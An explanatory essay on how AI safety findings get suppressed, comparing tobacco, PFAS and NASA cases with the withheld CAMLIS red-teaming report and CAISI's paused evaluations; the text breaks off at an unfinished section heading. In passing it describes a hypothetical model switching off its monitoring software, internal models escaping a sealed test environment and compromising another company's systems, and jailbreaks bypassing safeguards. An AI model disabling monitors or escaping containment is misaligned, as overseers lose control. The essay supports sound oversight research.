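# Keeping AI safety findings on the public record when someone wants them buried

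## What suppression is and where it can happen

An AI safety finding is a technical result that bears on how dangerous an AI system is. It might be a score from a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a company's estimate of the risk its models pose, or an account of a model breaking into somebody else's computers. Legislators, customers, insurers and other scientists rely on such findings because they can run few of the tests themselves. But most of the people who produce the findings answer to a funder, an employer or a government that can stop publication.

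The public record is what an outsider can find, read, date and cite without anyone's permission. It does not include a memo that a journalist has seen but cannot show to anybody. Suppression means keeping a finding from the public, or delaying or altering it, because it is unwelcome. Examples include banning a report, holding a result until a month after the product launch it should have informed, and making an author change "serious" to "moderate".

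Suppression is defined by its motive, so secrecy alone doesn't prove it. Justified withholding means keeping back a detail because publishing it would cause harm, and giving a reason that others can check. The exact steps a model took to get past a laboratory's safeguards are an obvious candidate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot share everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Danger to the public easily fits the definition of justified withholding. Commercial sensitivity fits it less well, because what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk, according to a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call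 for independent reviews* (2026).

Publication bias can unintentionally leave the same gaps in the record as suppression. Dull results tend to go unwritten, as when an evaluator tests a model for some ability, finds nothing and moves on to the next model without writing up the result. Researchers do not agree on how common this is, even in fields that have worried about it for decades. In the interviews for *Stakeholder views on publication bias in health services research*, 11 of the 16 people who gave an opinion thought such biases were prevalent and 5 thought they were rare.

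Ordinary quality review can also look like interference, since both involve asking an author to change a text. A developer that points out a broken test set-up is helping the author. One rough check is whether the reviewer would have wanted the same change if the result had been flattering. Another is who makes the final decision. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies get a defined chance to respond to findings and dispute them, that unresolved disputes stay visible in the record, and that companies have no discretion to suppress important information.

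Some of the few figures on how often funders try to suppress findings come from public health. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* surveyed researchers who had published trials of health programmes, and 18 of the 98 who answered the question (18%) reported at least one attempt at suppression. Nine had met a funder who was reluctant to publish because the results were unfavourable. Six said a funder had asked them to alter their conclusions, five said a funder had held findings back for a better moment, such as after an election, and three said a funder had asked them to leave out unfavourable findings. Government agencies with no dedicated research role had the worst record, while nobody funded by industry or philanthropy reported an incident. *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the survey, adds that only half of the researchers approached took part and that they were chosen from published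 trials. The 18% therefore leaves out any trial that a funder kept from being published at all.

### Who produces findings, and in which documents

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, produce many of the safety findings themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have staff who test models before and after release, and these staff have the advantage of direct access to the models.

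Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. METR, the one that comes up most often, is a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own and whether people could lose control of them. It accepts access and computing credits from developers but no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

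Governments have testing institutes too. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began as the AI Safety Institute and later became CAISI. It took its current name after President Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the order, and *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) gives the centre's new name.

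These organisations have very unequal power. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers largely control what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays, what gets published and how people interpret it.

Their findings reach the public in a few standard documents. One is the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a new model. It describes what the model can do, which tests the company ran and how the model did. The developer's staff write it, and it sometimes includes a passage on what outside evaluators found.

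In a risk report, which is wider in scope, a developer argues how much danger its models pose over some period and why its safeguards are good enough. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR. Such reports can contain information a company would rather not publicize. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against biological weapons, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

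An incident report describes what a system did in one event, how it got past the controls and what damage followed. Developers write most of these reports about their own systems, though outsiders sometimes take part. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had escaped a sealed test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe the visit in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

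### One evaluation, from commission to archive

Suppose that Tern, a nonprofit evaluator, wants to know whether a new model from a developer called Marlow can switch off the software that monitors it. (Both names are invented.) A foundation and a government agency each pay part of Tern's budget. When Tern runs the test, the model succeeds in 11 of 40 attempts.

Somebody first has to agree to the test. The foundation can decide that its priorities lie elsewhere, the agency can let its grant lapse, and Marlow can reply that this is a bad quarter. Strictly speaking, none of this is suppression, because there is no finding yet, but it is a way to prevent one. It also leaves almost no trace, since there are many innocent reasons for not commissioning a test. Charnock and colleagues warn of a selection effect, in which developers who control whether reviews happen may be readier to invite them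 when they expect good news.

Next, Tern needs access, and an unreleased model runs only on Marlow's computers. METR's list of published evaluations suggests how much this matters. METR wrote 12 of the 15 reports in partnership with a developer, and the other three concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. Marlow can refuse Tern access, supply a weaker version of the model, withhold documentation, or allow four days for a job that needs four weeks. Tern also has to consider whether Marlow will give it access next year. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts an evaluator as independent only if it can run its tests, repeat them, sustain them over time, and speak freely. The paper cites earlier work on how researchers who depend on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might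 jeopardize their future access.

By the second afternoon of the test, the monitoring software has cut out several times. Marlow can now close Tern's accounts, or hold Tern to the agreed finishing date just as the results become interesting. If Marlow's own engineers are running the test, a manager can move them to another project. A company may even have a right to withdraw. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each of the four developers in the pilot assessment could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information.

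The employer has the most power once the draft is written, while the finding exists only as a file on a few laptops. Tern's director, who hopes to work with Marlow again, might suggest dropping the comparison with a rival's model. METR has openly said that its need for good relations with companies affected some judgment calls, and that it left out certain unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A good editor would cut such claims too, so it is hard to tell from outside when a cut is improper. If the author works for Marlow, the company can shelve the draft and dismiss the author for objecting. In a government institute, officials can also classify the text, which makes disclosing it an offence.

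Contracts can allow a developer to suppress findings during review before publication. Redaction, the removal of a passage from a report before publication, is a smaller power than editorial control, the final say over what the report concludes and how. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information and leaving editorial control with the evaluator. Practice varies, even between two reviews of the same document by the same evaluator. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their text or redacted any part of it, and redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later. For that review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and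 METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. In the invented case, Marlow's lawyers might declare the success rate confidential, so that "11 of 40 attempts" becomes "some attempts". If the contract sets no deadline for review, Marlow could also delay publication indefinitely by sending more questions every month, without ever refusing permission.

Even when a report is finished, Marlow may ask Tern to hold it until after the launch, when it may be too late to matter. Marlow may also mention the result only in one line deep in the system card. If Marlow keeps the model for internal use, there may be no system card. One developer assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had committed to publishing evaluation results only for models it deployed. Governments can also withhold documents, even after a lawsuit, as in the dispute covered by The Information's *Trump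 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A published finding can still disappear, because a web page lasts only as long as its owner keeps it online. Tern might run out of money and lose its website. A new minister might have the agency's copy deleted. Marlow might replace a system card with a corrected version at the same address, leaving later readers unaware that the text had changed. METR (2026) avoided this problem when Anthropic revised a risk report that METR had already reviewed. It published an updated review, kept the original available beside it and described the differences.

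The earlier someone intervenes to suppress research, the less there is to notice. Deleting a published report leaves broken links and annoyed readers, while refusing a researcher access at the start may leave only an email.

### Four properties of protection

A mechanism for protecting findings can supply any of four things, and having one of them is no guarantee of the others.

If outsiders know that the finding exists, they can ask for it, and Marlow has to explain why it has not appeared. Often they don't know, for legitimate reasons. METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models, including the evaluation timeline and the developer's identity, to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. This is a sensible guard against leaks, but it also means that nobody outside would notice if a result never appeared.

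It may be impossible to change the content without anyone noticing. People can still edit the text, and often improve it, but a reader can see when "11 of 40" has become "some". One way to achieve this is to show an outsider both versions. For its review of a risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and the reasons given for them. The reader then has to trust METR.

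A person or organisation is free to release a finding only if they hold the text and can publish it without asking permission or risking a lawsuit, a prosecution or the loss of a job. Freedom to publish only a verdict is worth less than freedom to publish the evidence behind it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods for verifying safety claims. If Tern is allowed to report only that Marlow's monitoring "needs improvement", other researchers cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion.

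Finally, copies may survive, depending mainly on who controls them. Two copies held by organisations that answer to different people, preferably in different countries, are much harder to get rid of than ten copies on one agency's servers, which a single instruction can delete.

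## Historical cases: nicotine, PFAS and climate science

Scientists in other fields faced suppression long before anyone tested an AI model for dangerous abilities. Three cases are unusually well documented because lawsuits or official investigations uncovered internal documents. They concern a tobacco company's research on nicotine, two chemical companies' research on the compounds in non-stick pans, and a government agency's research on the climate.

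### Nicotine at Philip Morris

In 1980 the cigarette company Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, to set up a laboratory that tested drugs on rats. The company wanted a nicotine substitute with the same rewarding effect on the brain that didn't strain the heart. DeNoble later described the work in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, which the US government submitted in its lawsuit against the tobacco industry.

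Before DeNoble's team could judge a substitute, they had to measure how much rats wanted nicotine itself. They put each rat in a chamber with two levers, one that did nothing and one that sent a dose of nicotine into a vein. Similar published experiments had used food to get the rats pressing, which made it hard to tell whether the rats wanted the food or the nicotine. DeNoble's team left out the food and delivered each dose faster. The rats pressed the nicotine lever more and more often and kept pressing it. They stopped taking nicotine when given a drug that blocks its effects in the brain. A drug that blocks its effects only in the rest of the body made no difference.

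The rats self-administered nicotine, which is one of the standard warning signs that a drug is addictive, but not proof. They would not work as hard for nicotine as for cocaine, and DeNoble wrote memos reminding managers that self-administration alone does not make a drug addictive. Meanwhile, the tobacco industry was telling the public that nicotine was not addictive.

DeNoble asked for permission to publish in the autumn of 1982 and got it in January 1983. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted the paper and planned to print it that September, but in July two managers told him to withdraw it. As far as he remembers, they said the work was sensitive, the timing was wrong and the company would try to publish later. They also stopped him from presenting the results at a conference. The journal's editor confirmed in 1994 that the company had forced the withdrawal, according to Deseret News'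 *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine*. Experts said the paper would have been the first and best of its kind.

The only study that DeNoble's superiors at Philip Morris encouraged him to publish had a result more favourable to the company. The team took nicotine away from rats that were used to it and saw no change in their behaviour, which suggested that nicotine does not cause physical dependence. A manager wrote in a memo that this result was the most important one for the company and the industry.

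The company closed the laboratory on 5 April 1984. A manager told DeNoble to switch off the equipment and kill the animals, saying the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. When DeNoble went back the next week to open a safe, the data were gone too. His confidentiality agreement had no end date, and in 1985 the company used it to refuse him permission to publish. In 1986 he and his colleague Paul Mele presented another of their nicotine studies at a conference without permission. A company lawyer wrote to tell DeNoble that he had broken the agreement. That year they also sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology*, again without permission, but both attempts to publish the lever-pressing study failed.

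Investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contacted DeNoble in February 1994, and he told them about the secrecy agreement. In March he met the staff of Henry Waxman, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on health. Waxman released copies of the study on 31 March, and DeNoble testified on 28 April, almost eleven years after the paper's withdrawal. The Surgeon General had declared nicotine addictive in 1988, so the paper was missing for the five years before that declaration, when it would have mattered most.

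Philip Morris denied suppressing anything. In a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994), it said that it had never sought an injunction against DeNoble's research, that nearly all industries review their employees' papers, and that he had published five papers based on his nicotine work there. This is a weak defence, because a company hardly needs an injunction when it can give its employee an order, and the papers it allowed are little evidence about the one it stopped.

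Papers from another cigarette company, Brown & Williamson, came out in the same months. A paralegal at a law firm working for the company had secretly copied thousands of pages, and in May 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 of them to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco. His university later built a public library of tobacco documents. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel called nicotine addictive. A federal judge eventually ruled that Philip Morris, Brown & Williamson and others had suppressed research and destroyed documents, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported.

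Some of DeNoble's results stayed hidden even longer. His team found that nicotine and acetaldehyde, another component of smoke, had a combined effect greater than the sum of their separate effects. Philip Morris supported this research enthusiastically and gave acetaldehyde a code name. When DeNoble testified in the government's lawsuit, he still knew of no scientific journal that had published the result.

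### PFAS at DuPont and 3M

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and barely break down in the environment or the body. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in non-stick pans, fabrics, food packaging and firefighting foam. The two main American producers were 3M, which makes Scotchgard, and DuPont, which made Teflon. Most of the companies' internal research concerned one compound, PFOA, which they called C8.

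*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared 39 internal documents from 1961 to 2006 with published research. The documents came from Robert Bilott, the first lawyer to sue DuPont successfully over PFAS. In 1961, DuPont's chief of toxicology found that Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and advised handling them "with extreme care". A 1970 document described C8 as highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1979, two dogs died two days after a single dose of a closely related salt. 3M's researchers also found PFAS in fish during the 1970s, according to the review *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*.

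In 1980 and 1981 the companies looked into their workers' pregnancies. In two of eight pregnancies at DuPont, the baby was born with eye defects. Eight pregnancies are far too few to establish a cause, but in a 1981 study of pregnant rats, researchers attributed eye changes in the fetuses to C8. DuPont moved women out of jobs that exposed them to C8 and presented the move as a precaution. In April 1981 it told employees that it knew of no evidence of birth defects caused by C8 at DuPont.

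The companies suppressed these findings mostly by marking the reports confidential and not publishing them. In one case, executives wanted a memo destroyed. US law required DuPont to report substantial risks to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but the company did not.

Sometimes the company also softened a result before it became a finding. In 1978, DuPont's physician reported raised liver enzymes in an "unusually large percentage" of employees who worked near Teflon, nearly four times the level among those who worked elsewhere. DuPont had two laboratories re-examine the tests. The laboratories defined the normal range differently, and DuPont adopted the more permissive definition and concluded that there was no conclusive evidence of a health problem. Anyone who obtained only the final report would have had little reason to worry. The equivalent for an AI evaluation would be raising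 the threshold for "dangerous" after seeing the score.

The length of the delay depends on what counts as public knowledge. Gaber and her co-authors put it at forty years, roughly from the 1970 document to 2011, when a scientific panel set up under a legal settlement established that PFOA harms people. That is the longest reasonable measure. Their own literature review shows that published animal studies were reporting liver damage and tumours in the 1980s, and that some researchers were already warning of a severe health risk. By another of their measures, the companies had several studies showing harm at least 21 years before public research reported such effects.

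Gaber and colleagues acknowledge how few documents they had. The 39 documents are a small sample of what two large companies wrote in 45 years, and they reached the archive through a lawyer who was suing one of the companies. They can show that the companies knew particular things by particular dates, but they don't reliably show how often the companies handled a bad result properly.

The secret came out because a landowner named Tennant sued DuPont in 1998 over waste containing PFOA. In American lawsuits, each side can force the other to hand over relevant documents, and DuPont's files showed that the companies had evidence of harm by 1976. The EPA took action against DuPont in 2004 for failing to report. DuPont settled for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.2 million of environmental projects, which together came to less than 2% of one year's revenue from PFOA.

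### Climate science at NASA

NASA's climate scientists could still publish in journals, but they could not control whether the public heard about their work. The agency's headquarters press office, under political appointees, decided on news releases and interviews. Fourteen senators asked for an investigation in 2006, which led to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008). The investigators interviewed 59 witnesses and read more than 10,000 pages. They concluded that from the autumn of 2004 to early 2006, the press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in the channels it controlled.

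The methods were mostly small. NASA's press office postponed a press conference on air pollution results from October 2004 until December, after the presidential election. It turned news releases into web features, which journalists rarely read. In 2005 a scientist drafted a release saying that the ozone hole was larger than the year before and the fifth largest on record. The published version opened by saying that the hole was smaller than in previous years. This was technically correct, but it led reporters to ask the scientist why the hole was shrinking. Some scientists began to tone down their own drafts, and others gave up. NASA issued 48 climate-related releases in 2004 and 12 in 2005, while its total number of releases fell only from 734 to 681.

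The investigators could confirm only one outright refusal. In 2003 NASA's press office cancelled a release about a study which found that leaks from hydrogen fuel cells could damage the ozone layer, while the White House was promoting hydrogen cars. The California Institute of Technology, whose scientists had worked on the study, issued its own release. The University of Colorado did the same in 2005, when a long review made NASA miss its deadline for a release on shrinking Arctic ice. Because the research was joint, the universities could publicize the findings without NASA's approval.

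The best-known complaint came from James Hansen, who directed NASA's climate institute in New York. In December 2005 he gave a lecture on the dangers of warming, and his institute posted data suggesting that 2005 was the warmest year in a century. Headquarters had the data taken down for a day and demanded advance approval of interviews. When National Public Radio asked to interview Hansen, a press officer offered his superiors instead, and the broadcaster declined. Another press officer admitted warning of "dire consequences" if Hansen did the interview. Hansen told his story to *The New York Times*, which published it on 29 January 2006. Five days later NASA's head issued a statement on scientific openness, and the agency issued a new media policy in March.

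Hansen still gave about 20 interviews that winter. The press officials said in their defence that scientists' drafts were too technical for the public. One career press officer agreed that scientists sometimes exaggerated, and other scientists had made some of the disputed edits. The NASA Office of Inspector General found no direct evidence that the White House had edited releases. It found the scientists' account more persuasive, but it could not settle many individual complaints because nobody had kept records of who changed what.

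One especially useful email recorded two senior officials' oral instructions to monitor Hansen. A press chief at another NASA centre had written the instructions down and emailed them back to the officials for confirmation. Both officials later said they had never received the email, but a forensic examination found it on one official's computer, along with evidence that someone had read it on his phone and forwarded it.

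| Case | Date found | Date public | Who suppressed it | Route out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine self-administration | 1982 | 1994 | Philip Morris's management | FDA and congressional inquiries |
| Toxicity of PFAS | From 1961 | 1980s for some harm to animals; 2011 for harm to people | DuPont and 3M | Lawsuits |
| NASA climate research | 2003 to 2006 | Journals: no delay found; press: up to about two months late, or never | Political appointees in the press office | Partner universities, newspapers and Congress |

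The delays were shortest where scientists already had another way to publish. DeNoble had sent his draft to a colleague outside the company, but his contract barred him from publishing it. The PFAS toxicologists worked for companies that controlled the data and the right to release it. Employees of AI developers are mostly in the same position.

### How common suppression is

Three cases cannot show how often findings are suppressed, so researchers have tried surveys. The 2021 survey *He who pays the piper calls the tune* identified 208 trials of health programmes from 42 published reviews and asked one author of each trial about it. It received responses about 104 trials, and 18% of the researchers reported an attempt at suppression. The questionnaire listed seven things a funder might have done, such as discouraging the researchers from presenting their results to interested groups or trying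 to discredit the team. Respondents could answer "not at all", "a little" or "substantially" for each. An answer of "a little" was enough to count, so the 18% includes both funders who blocked a result and funders who only complained about one.

The figure could be too high or too low because some authors did not reply. Those with a grievance may be more likely to answer, and those who still depend on the funder may be afraid to. The rate would be 9% if none of the authors who did not reply had experienced suppression, and 59% if all of them had. The evidence that general government agencies have a poor record is also weak. Of the authors they funded, 28% reported suppression, compared with 19% of those funded by dedicated research agencies, but with so few cases the gap could easily be due to chance.

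Government and industry scientists may face more suppression than academics. In a survey of Australian ecologists that the same paper cites, 34% of those in government and 30% of those in industry reported suppression, compared with 5% in universities. The suppression mainly affected internal communication and contact with the media.

The largest of these surveys covered Canadian government scientists. Their union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, hired a polling company to run it, and *The Big Chill* (2013) reports the results. Of the 15,398 members invited, 4,069 (26%) took part. Among respondents, 37% said that in the past five years managers or public relations staff had prevented them from answering a question from the public or media that they had the expertise to answer. When asked how often anyone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out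 or alter technical information or conclusions in a government document, 24% said often or sometimes, and a further 19% said rarely. These figures include requests from businesses and campaigners as well as from bosses. Counting only requests from managers and political staff, 19% said often or sometimes.

Nearly half (48%) also said they knew of cases in which their department had suppressed or declined to release information and left a misleading impression. This is weak evidence of how common such cases were, because many scientists could know of the same one.

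PIPSC gives a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, which covers only the chance variation in a random sample. But these people chose to answer, at their union's invitation, during a public row about the muzzling of scientists. Under the same extreme assumptions as in the trial survey, the share prevented from answering a question could be anywhere from about 10% to 83%. One advantage of the union's survey is that it went to staff whether or not they had published anything, so it could reach people whose work was never published.

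Results also depend heavily on the question. In a later Canadian study, described in The Conversation's *Canadian scientists are still being muzzled and that risks undermining climate policy*, 92% of environmental researchers reported interference with their research or their ability to talk about it. At NASA, by contrast, auditors surveyed 287 people who had written technical work and none reported suppression, because the problem was in the press office. An email inviting all NASA staff to report censorship of climate research brought 11 replies, none of them relevant. Yet all 15 press officers interviewed by investigators about climate news said it got special treatment.

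### The cases nobody hears about

Suppression eventually failed in every case here. If a company shelves a result and its author changes jobs and keeps quiet, historians have nothing to find. Suppression therefore succeeds more often than it appears to from the known cases, and probably lasts longer. One nicotine paper came out after a delay of eleven years. Another paper withdrawn in the same month and never released would by now have been delayed more than forty years, but it would not appear in any list of known cases.

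These cases may also give a misleading idea of which routes work. Congress, courts and newspapers appear in all of them partly because they produce testimony, archives and headlines. An evaluator who quietly persuades a company's lawyers to let a paragraph stand leaves no such record, even if this happens far more often. The known cases also don't show how many people took a finding to a reporter or a regulator without success. DeNoble's failed attempts in 1985 and 1986 are on record only because he succeeded in 1994.

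Calculating a success rate would require a list of findings compiled before anyone knew which would be unwelcome. Medicine has something close to this for antidepressants, where researchers could compare the published trials with a regulator's files and count the unpublished ones.

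## AI findings withheld by companies and governments

The evidence is thinner for AI than for nicotine or PFAS, where the record includes internal memos and sworn testimony. Most of the AI cases became public through journalists citing anonymous sources, so it matters which parts of each story someone has confirmed on the record.

| Case | Stage it hit | On the record | Only from unnamed sources |
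|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a 2024 exercise at the CAMLIS conference | Finished report, before publication | A participant's statement that the report never appeared | The political motive |
| Model evaluations by CAISI, 2026 | Publication | An executive order on classified testing, and a senator's protest | The instruction to stop and who gave it |
| OpenAI's economic research, 2025 | Choice of topic and internal review | A researcher's departure, and an earlier colleague's public complaint | That the company avoided publishing bad news |
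| British tests of American models, 2026 | Access to the model | No official statement when the story broke | The White House's request |

### The red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. In the autumn of 2024 Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, held an online red-teaming contest with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that CAISI is part of. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers then picked red teamers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held in person that October in Arlington, Virginia, at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security.

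Several of the organisers co-wrote *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), which describes both events. At CAMLIS, four companies submitted products for attack. The red teamers split into two teams and tried to make each product misbehave in six ways taken from AI 600-1, NIST's list of the risks of generative AI. They also judged whether the list was useful for this kind of testing.

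WIRED first reported the results in August 2025, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises its story. Over two days, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways round the products' safeguards. Llama, Meta's open model, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The other targets were an avatar generator from Synthesia, a platform for building AI models called Anote, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. Some of the products revealed personal data or gave advice on cyberattacks. The researchers also found some of the categories in NIST's list too vague to use.

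They wrote all this up in a report that never appeared. One participant said so publicly in a short post on a Williams College blog titled *unofficial publication* (2025).

The reason is much less certain. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the aim was to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The participant gives the date as January 2025, the month of the handover, but draws no conclusion from it. The published accounts don't name the official who made the decision or mention an order from Trump's side. If WIRED's sources are right, somebody dropped the report because they expected trouble, much as some NASA scientists started toning down their own press releases.

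The reasons may not have been purely partisan. A former NIST employee told WIRED that releasing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on tobacco and climate change.

Another participant, who stayed anonymous, suspected that the new administration's hostility to diversity programmes was to blame. This fits with the administration's July 2025 AI plan, which called for removing "misinformation" and "diversity, equity, and inclusion" from NIST's framework, although the same plan also called for the kind of red teaming that the unpublished report describes. Posting the finished report would have taken very little effort, so the theory that the government had lost interest in these risks and turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction is a poor explanation for withholding it. NIST might have had a better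 reason, such as giving the four companies time to fix their products, but NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

At least some of the people who could fix the problems probably knew about them. Company representatives attended, and the Williams blogger recalls in *Red Teaming 2* talking to staff from the government's cybersecurity agency, the White House science office and NIST. Everyone else, including businesses that had built products on Llama, had to wait until August 2025. They then got only a total and a few examples, which is not enough to repeat the attacks or check whether a later version still fails.

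Humane Intelligence was outside the government and could speak about the exercise, a little like the universities that publicized NASA's joint research, but it did so cautiously. Kennedy and colleagues presented a paper at the same conference a year later. They referred to "scientifically significant results" but printed no figures from the exercise, and they called the organisation's partner at CAMLIS an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

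The missing report is easy to confuse with Amironesei, Godil and colleagues' *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025), which NIST did publish. That report covers NIST's ARIA pilot, which included the online contest. The Decoder describes the CAMLIS exercise as part of ARIA too, but Kennedy and colleagues treat the two separately. The ARIA report came out in November 2025, about a year after the testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, and testers used them to ask about television series and plan meals and trips.

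These tasks were deliberately tame. Testers tried to get a chatbot to give away the end of a series, as a stand-in for revealing private or dangerous information. In one set of calibrated judgements, reviewers found a broken rule 49 times and no broken rule 218 times. NIST (2025) labelled the applications in its example scores only as A, B and C, so a customer cannot tell from the scores whose product did badly.

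The ARIA report shows that NIST could still publish red-teaming results under the new administration, at least on topics such as spoilers and recipes. It does not establish why NIST left the CAMLIS report unpublished, and it is not proof that NIST eventually released those findings.

### The pause in CAISI's model evaluations

The CAMLIS case concerns one report, but in June 2026 the US government reportedly stopped a series of them. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May, according to the Miami Herald, and had published some of its findings, including two evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

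On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The centre would continue testing models and working with other agencies, but the public might no longer see the results.

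President Trump had signed the order, Executive Order 14409, a week earlier. Its full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no instruction to stop publishing and does not mention CAISI.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer those models for government access up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't provide for sharing them with the public. NIST's only role is as one of several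 bodies consulted. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, the *Journal* reported. That concern is serious and would easily justify withholding the details of a successful attack, but it is harder to see how it would justify pausing every report. The pause covered the centre's model reviews in general, although the order's secret tests cover only hacking.

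Nobody in the government has given outsiders a reason they could check, either. When asked about the pause, a White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. So the pause does not meet the definition of justified withholding. It also doesn't clearly meet the definition of suppression, because no source has pointed to a result that officials found unwelcome. Officials may have wanted the security agencies to control all testing of dangerous abilities.

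Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the administration's work on cybersecurity, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's published work had warned American businesses against using unsafe Chinese models. He asked the two officials to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", wording that would still allow a lot of secrecy. The title of his press release four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), was firmer than the request in his letter.

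Budd's letter is good evidence that the pause worried at least one member of the president's own party, but it doesn't independently confirm the pause, because he cites the *Journal* for it. He also seems to have misread the order slightly. He writes that the NSA's director decides when to share the secret assessments, but under the order the director decides only which models are covered. The order doesn't specify who decides what is "appropriate" to share.

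Five months later the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to an Associated Press investigation carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director had been hired and fired within days in April, a successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials finished the order's voluntary testing framework in August, but the White House has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If the pause was meant to last only until the order took effect, it has been surprisingly long.

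Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. They stayed anonymous to protect current employees. Critics fear the White House could have findings altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

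The second view deserves some weight, because a centre with a small budget and no permanent director is easy to ignore, and the White House could help it get models to test and people to test them. But influence inside the government does little for the public record, since the centre could become much more important to the president and still publish nothing. The Associated Press draws a comparison with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public.

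On 24 November, the centre asked for comments on a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is the administration's term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using it.) The guide explains how to run tests but does not report results, so the pause seems to apply to findings about particular models rather than to everything the centre writes.

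No statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so the government could do all this without changing a law. A pause at this stage is also hard for outsiders to measure, because they don't know which models the centre has tested since June. They cannot count the missing reports or ask for one by name. At CAMLIS, by contrast, dozens of people knew that a particular report existed and could complain when it didn't appear.

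### OpenAI's economic research

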